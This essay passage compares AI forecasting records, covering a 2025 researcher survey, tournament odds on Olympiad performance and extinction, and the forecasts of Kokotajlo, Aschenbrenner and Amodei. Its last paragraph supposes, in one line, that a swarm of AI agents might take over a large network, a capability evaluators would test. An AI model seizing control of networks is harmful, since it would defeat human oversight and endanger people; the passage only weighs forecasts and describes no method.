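There is little survey evidence. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found a divide between people at frontier companies and academics, who were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth. The sample was small, and the interviews can't show whether the difference came from what company researchers can see, who ends up working at the companies, or the shares they own. Amodei has since said that AI has begun to drive its own progress, which makes the company researchers' view look more plausible than it did at the time.

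A larger comparison covers AI specialists in general, many of whom never worked at a frontier company. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it an average chance of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. AI did reach that standard by 2025, so both groups were too sceptical, but the specialists were less so. In the same tournament, the typical specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the typical superforecaster at 0.38 percent. The specialists' better forecast on mathematics is only a weak reason to listen to them on extinction, because extinction also depends on how governments and companies respond.

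### The record of former insiders

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, has perhaps the best-known forecasting record of any former insider. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story of the future. *What 2026 Looks Like* anticipated models that reason in writing before they answer, training runs costing $100 million, and American restrictions on exports of AI chips. It also predicted an internet divided into rival zones of propaganda and censorship, which has happened much less. Kokotajlo wrote it before he joined OpenAI in 2022, so his most impressive forecast isn't evidence that inside access improves predictions. OpenAI may have hired him partly because he was already good at forecasting, and that kind of selection would be a reason to give insiders' opinions more weight.

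After he left, he made his next major forecast in *AI 2027*, published with colleagues in April 2025, which described AI automating its own development during 2027. The group later found that progress in 2025 had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, so the forecast was too fast, but it was much closer than most people's. If progress has since accelerated as Amodei describes, the scenario may turn out more accurate than its first year suggested.

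Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in the same month that Kokotajlo left, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected chatbots to turn into agents that could work like colleagues. Three months before OpenAI released o1, he also argued that models would gain a great deal from more time to think. All of this has held up well. He may have known about the work on o1 from his time at OpenAI, but he wrote that he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Gossip in San Francisco often starts with insiders, so it is hard to separate what he learned as an outsider from inside information. But his argument mostly extended published trends, and outsiders could have checked it line by line. He later started an investment fund that bets on his view, which shows that he means it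 but also gives him a reason to promote it.

Insiders who stay have also misjudged timing. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. By that autumn he could say this was roughly true at Anthropic, but it was far from true at most companies. He had a good view of his own workplace but overestimated how quickly others would follow.

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner are also a selected sample. People remember them because they were largely right, and nobody keeps a list of the OpenAI employees who privately predicted something else. Their success shows that insiders can forecast well and that their published reasoning deserves attention, but it doesn't show how well a typical engineer would forecast.

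Nobody has a track record on the most important question, whether humanity will go extinct. Suppose one insider gives a 10 percent chance of human extinction within ten years, another gives 1 percent, and everyone is still alive in 2036. The first insider gave that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent, so it favours the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Outsiders can learn more from worried insiders' shorter-term predictions. Amodei's window of six to twelve months ends between March and September 2027, and by then evaluators should be able to test whether a swarm of agents could take over a large network.
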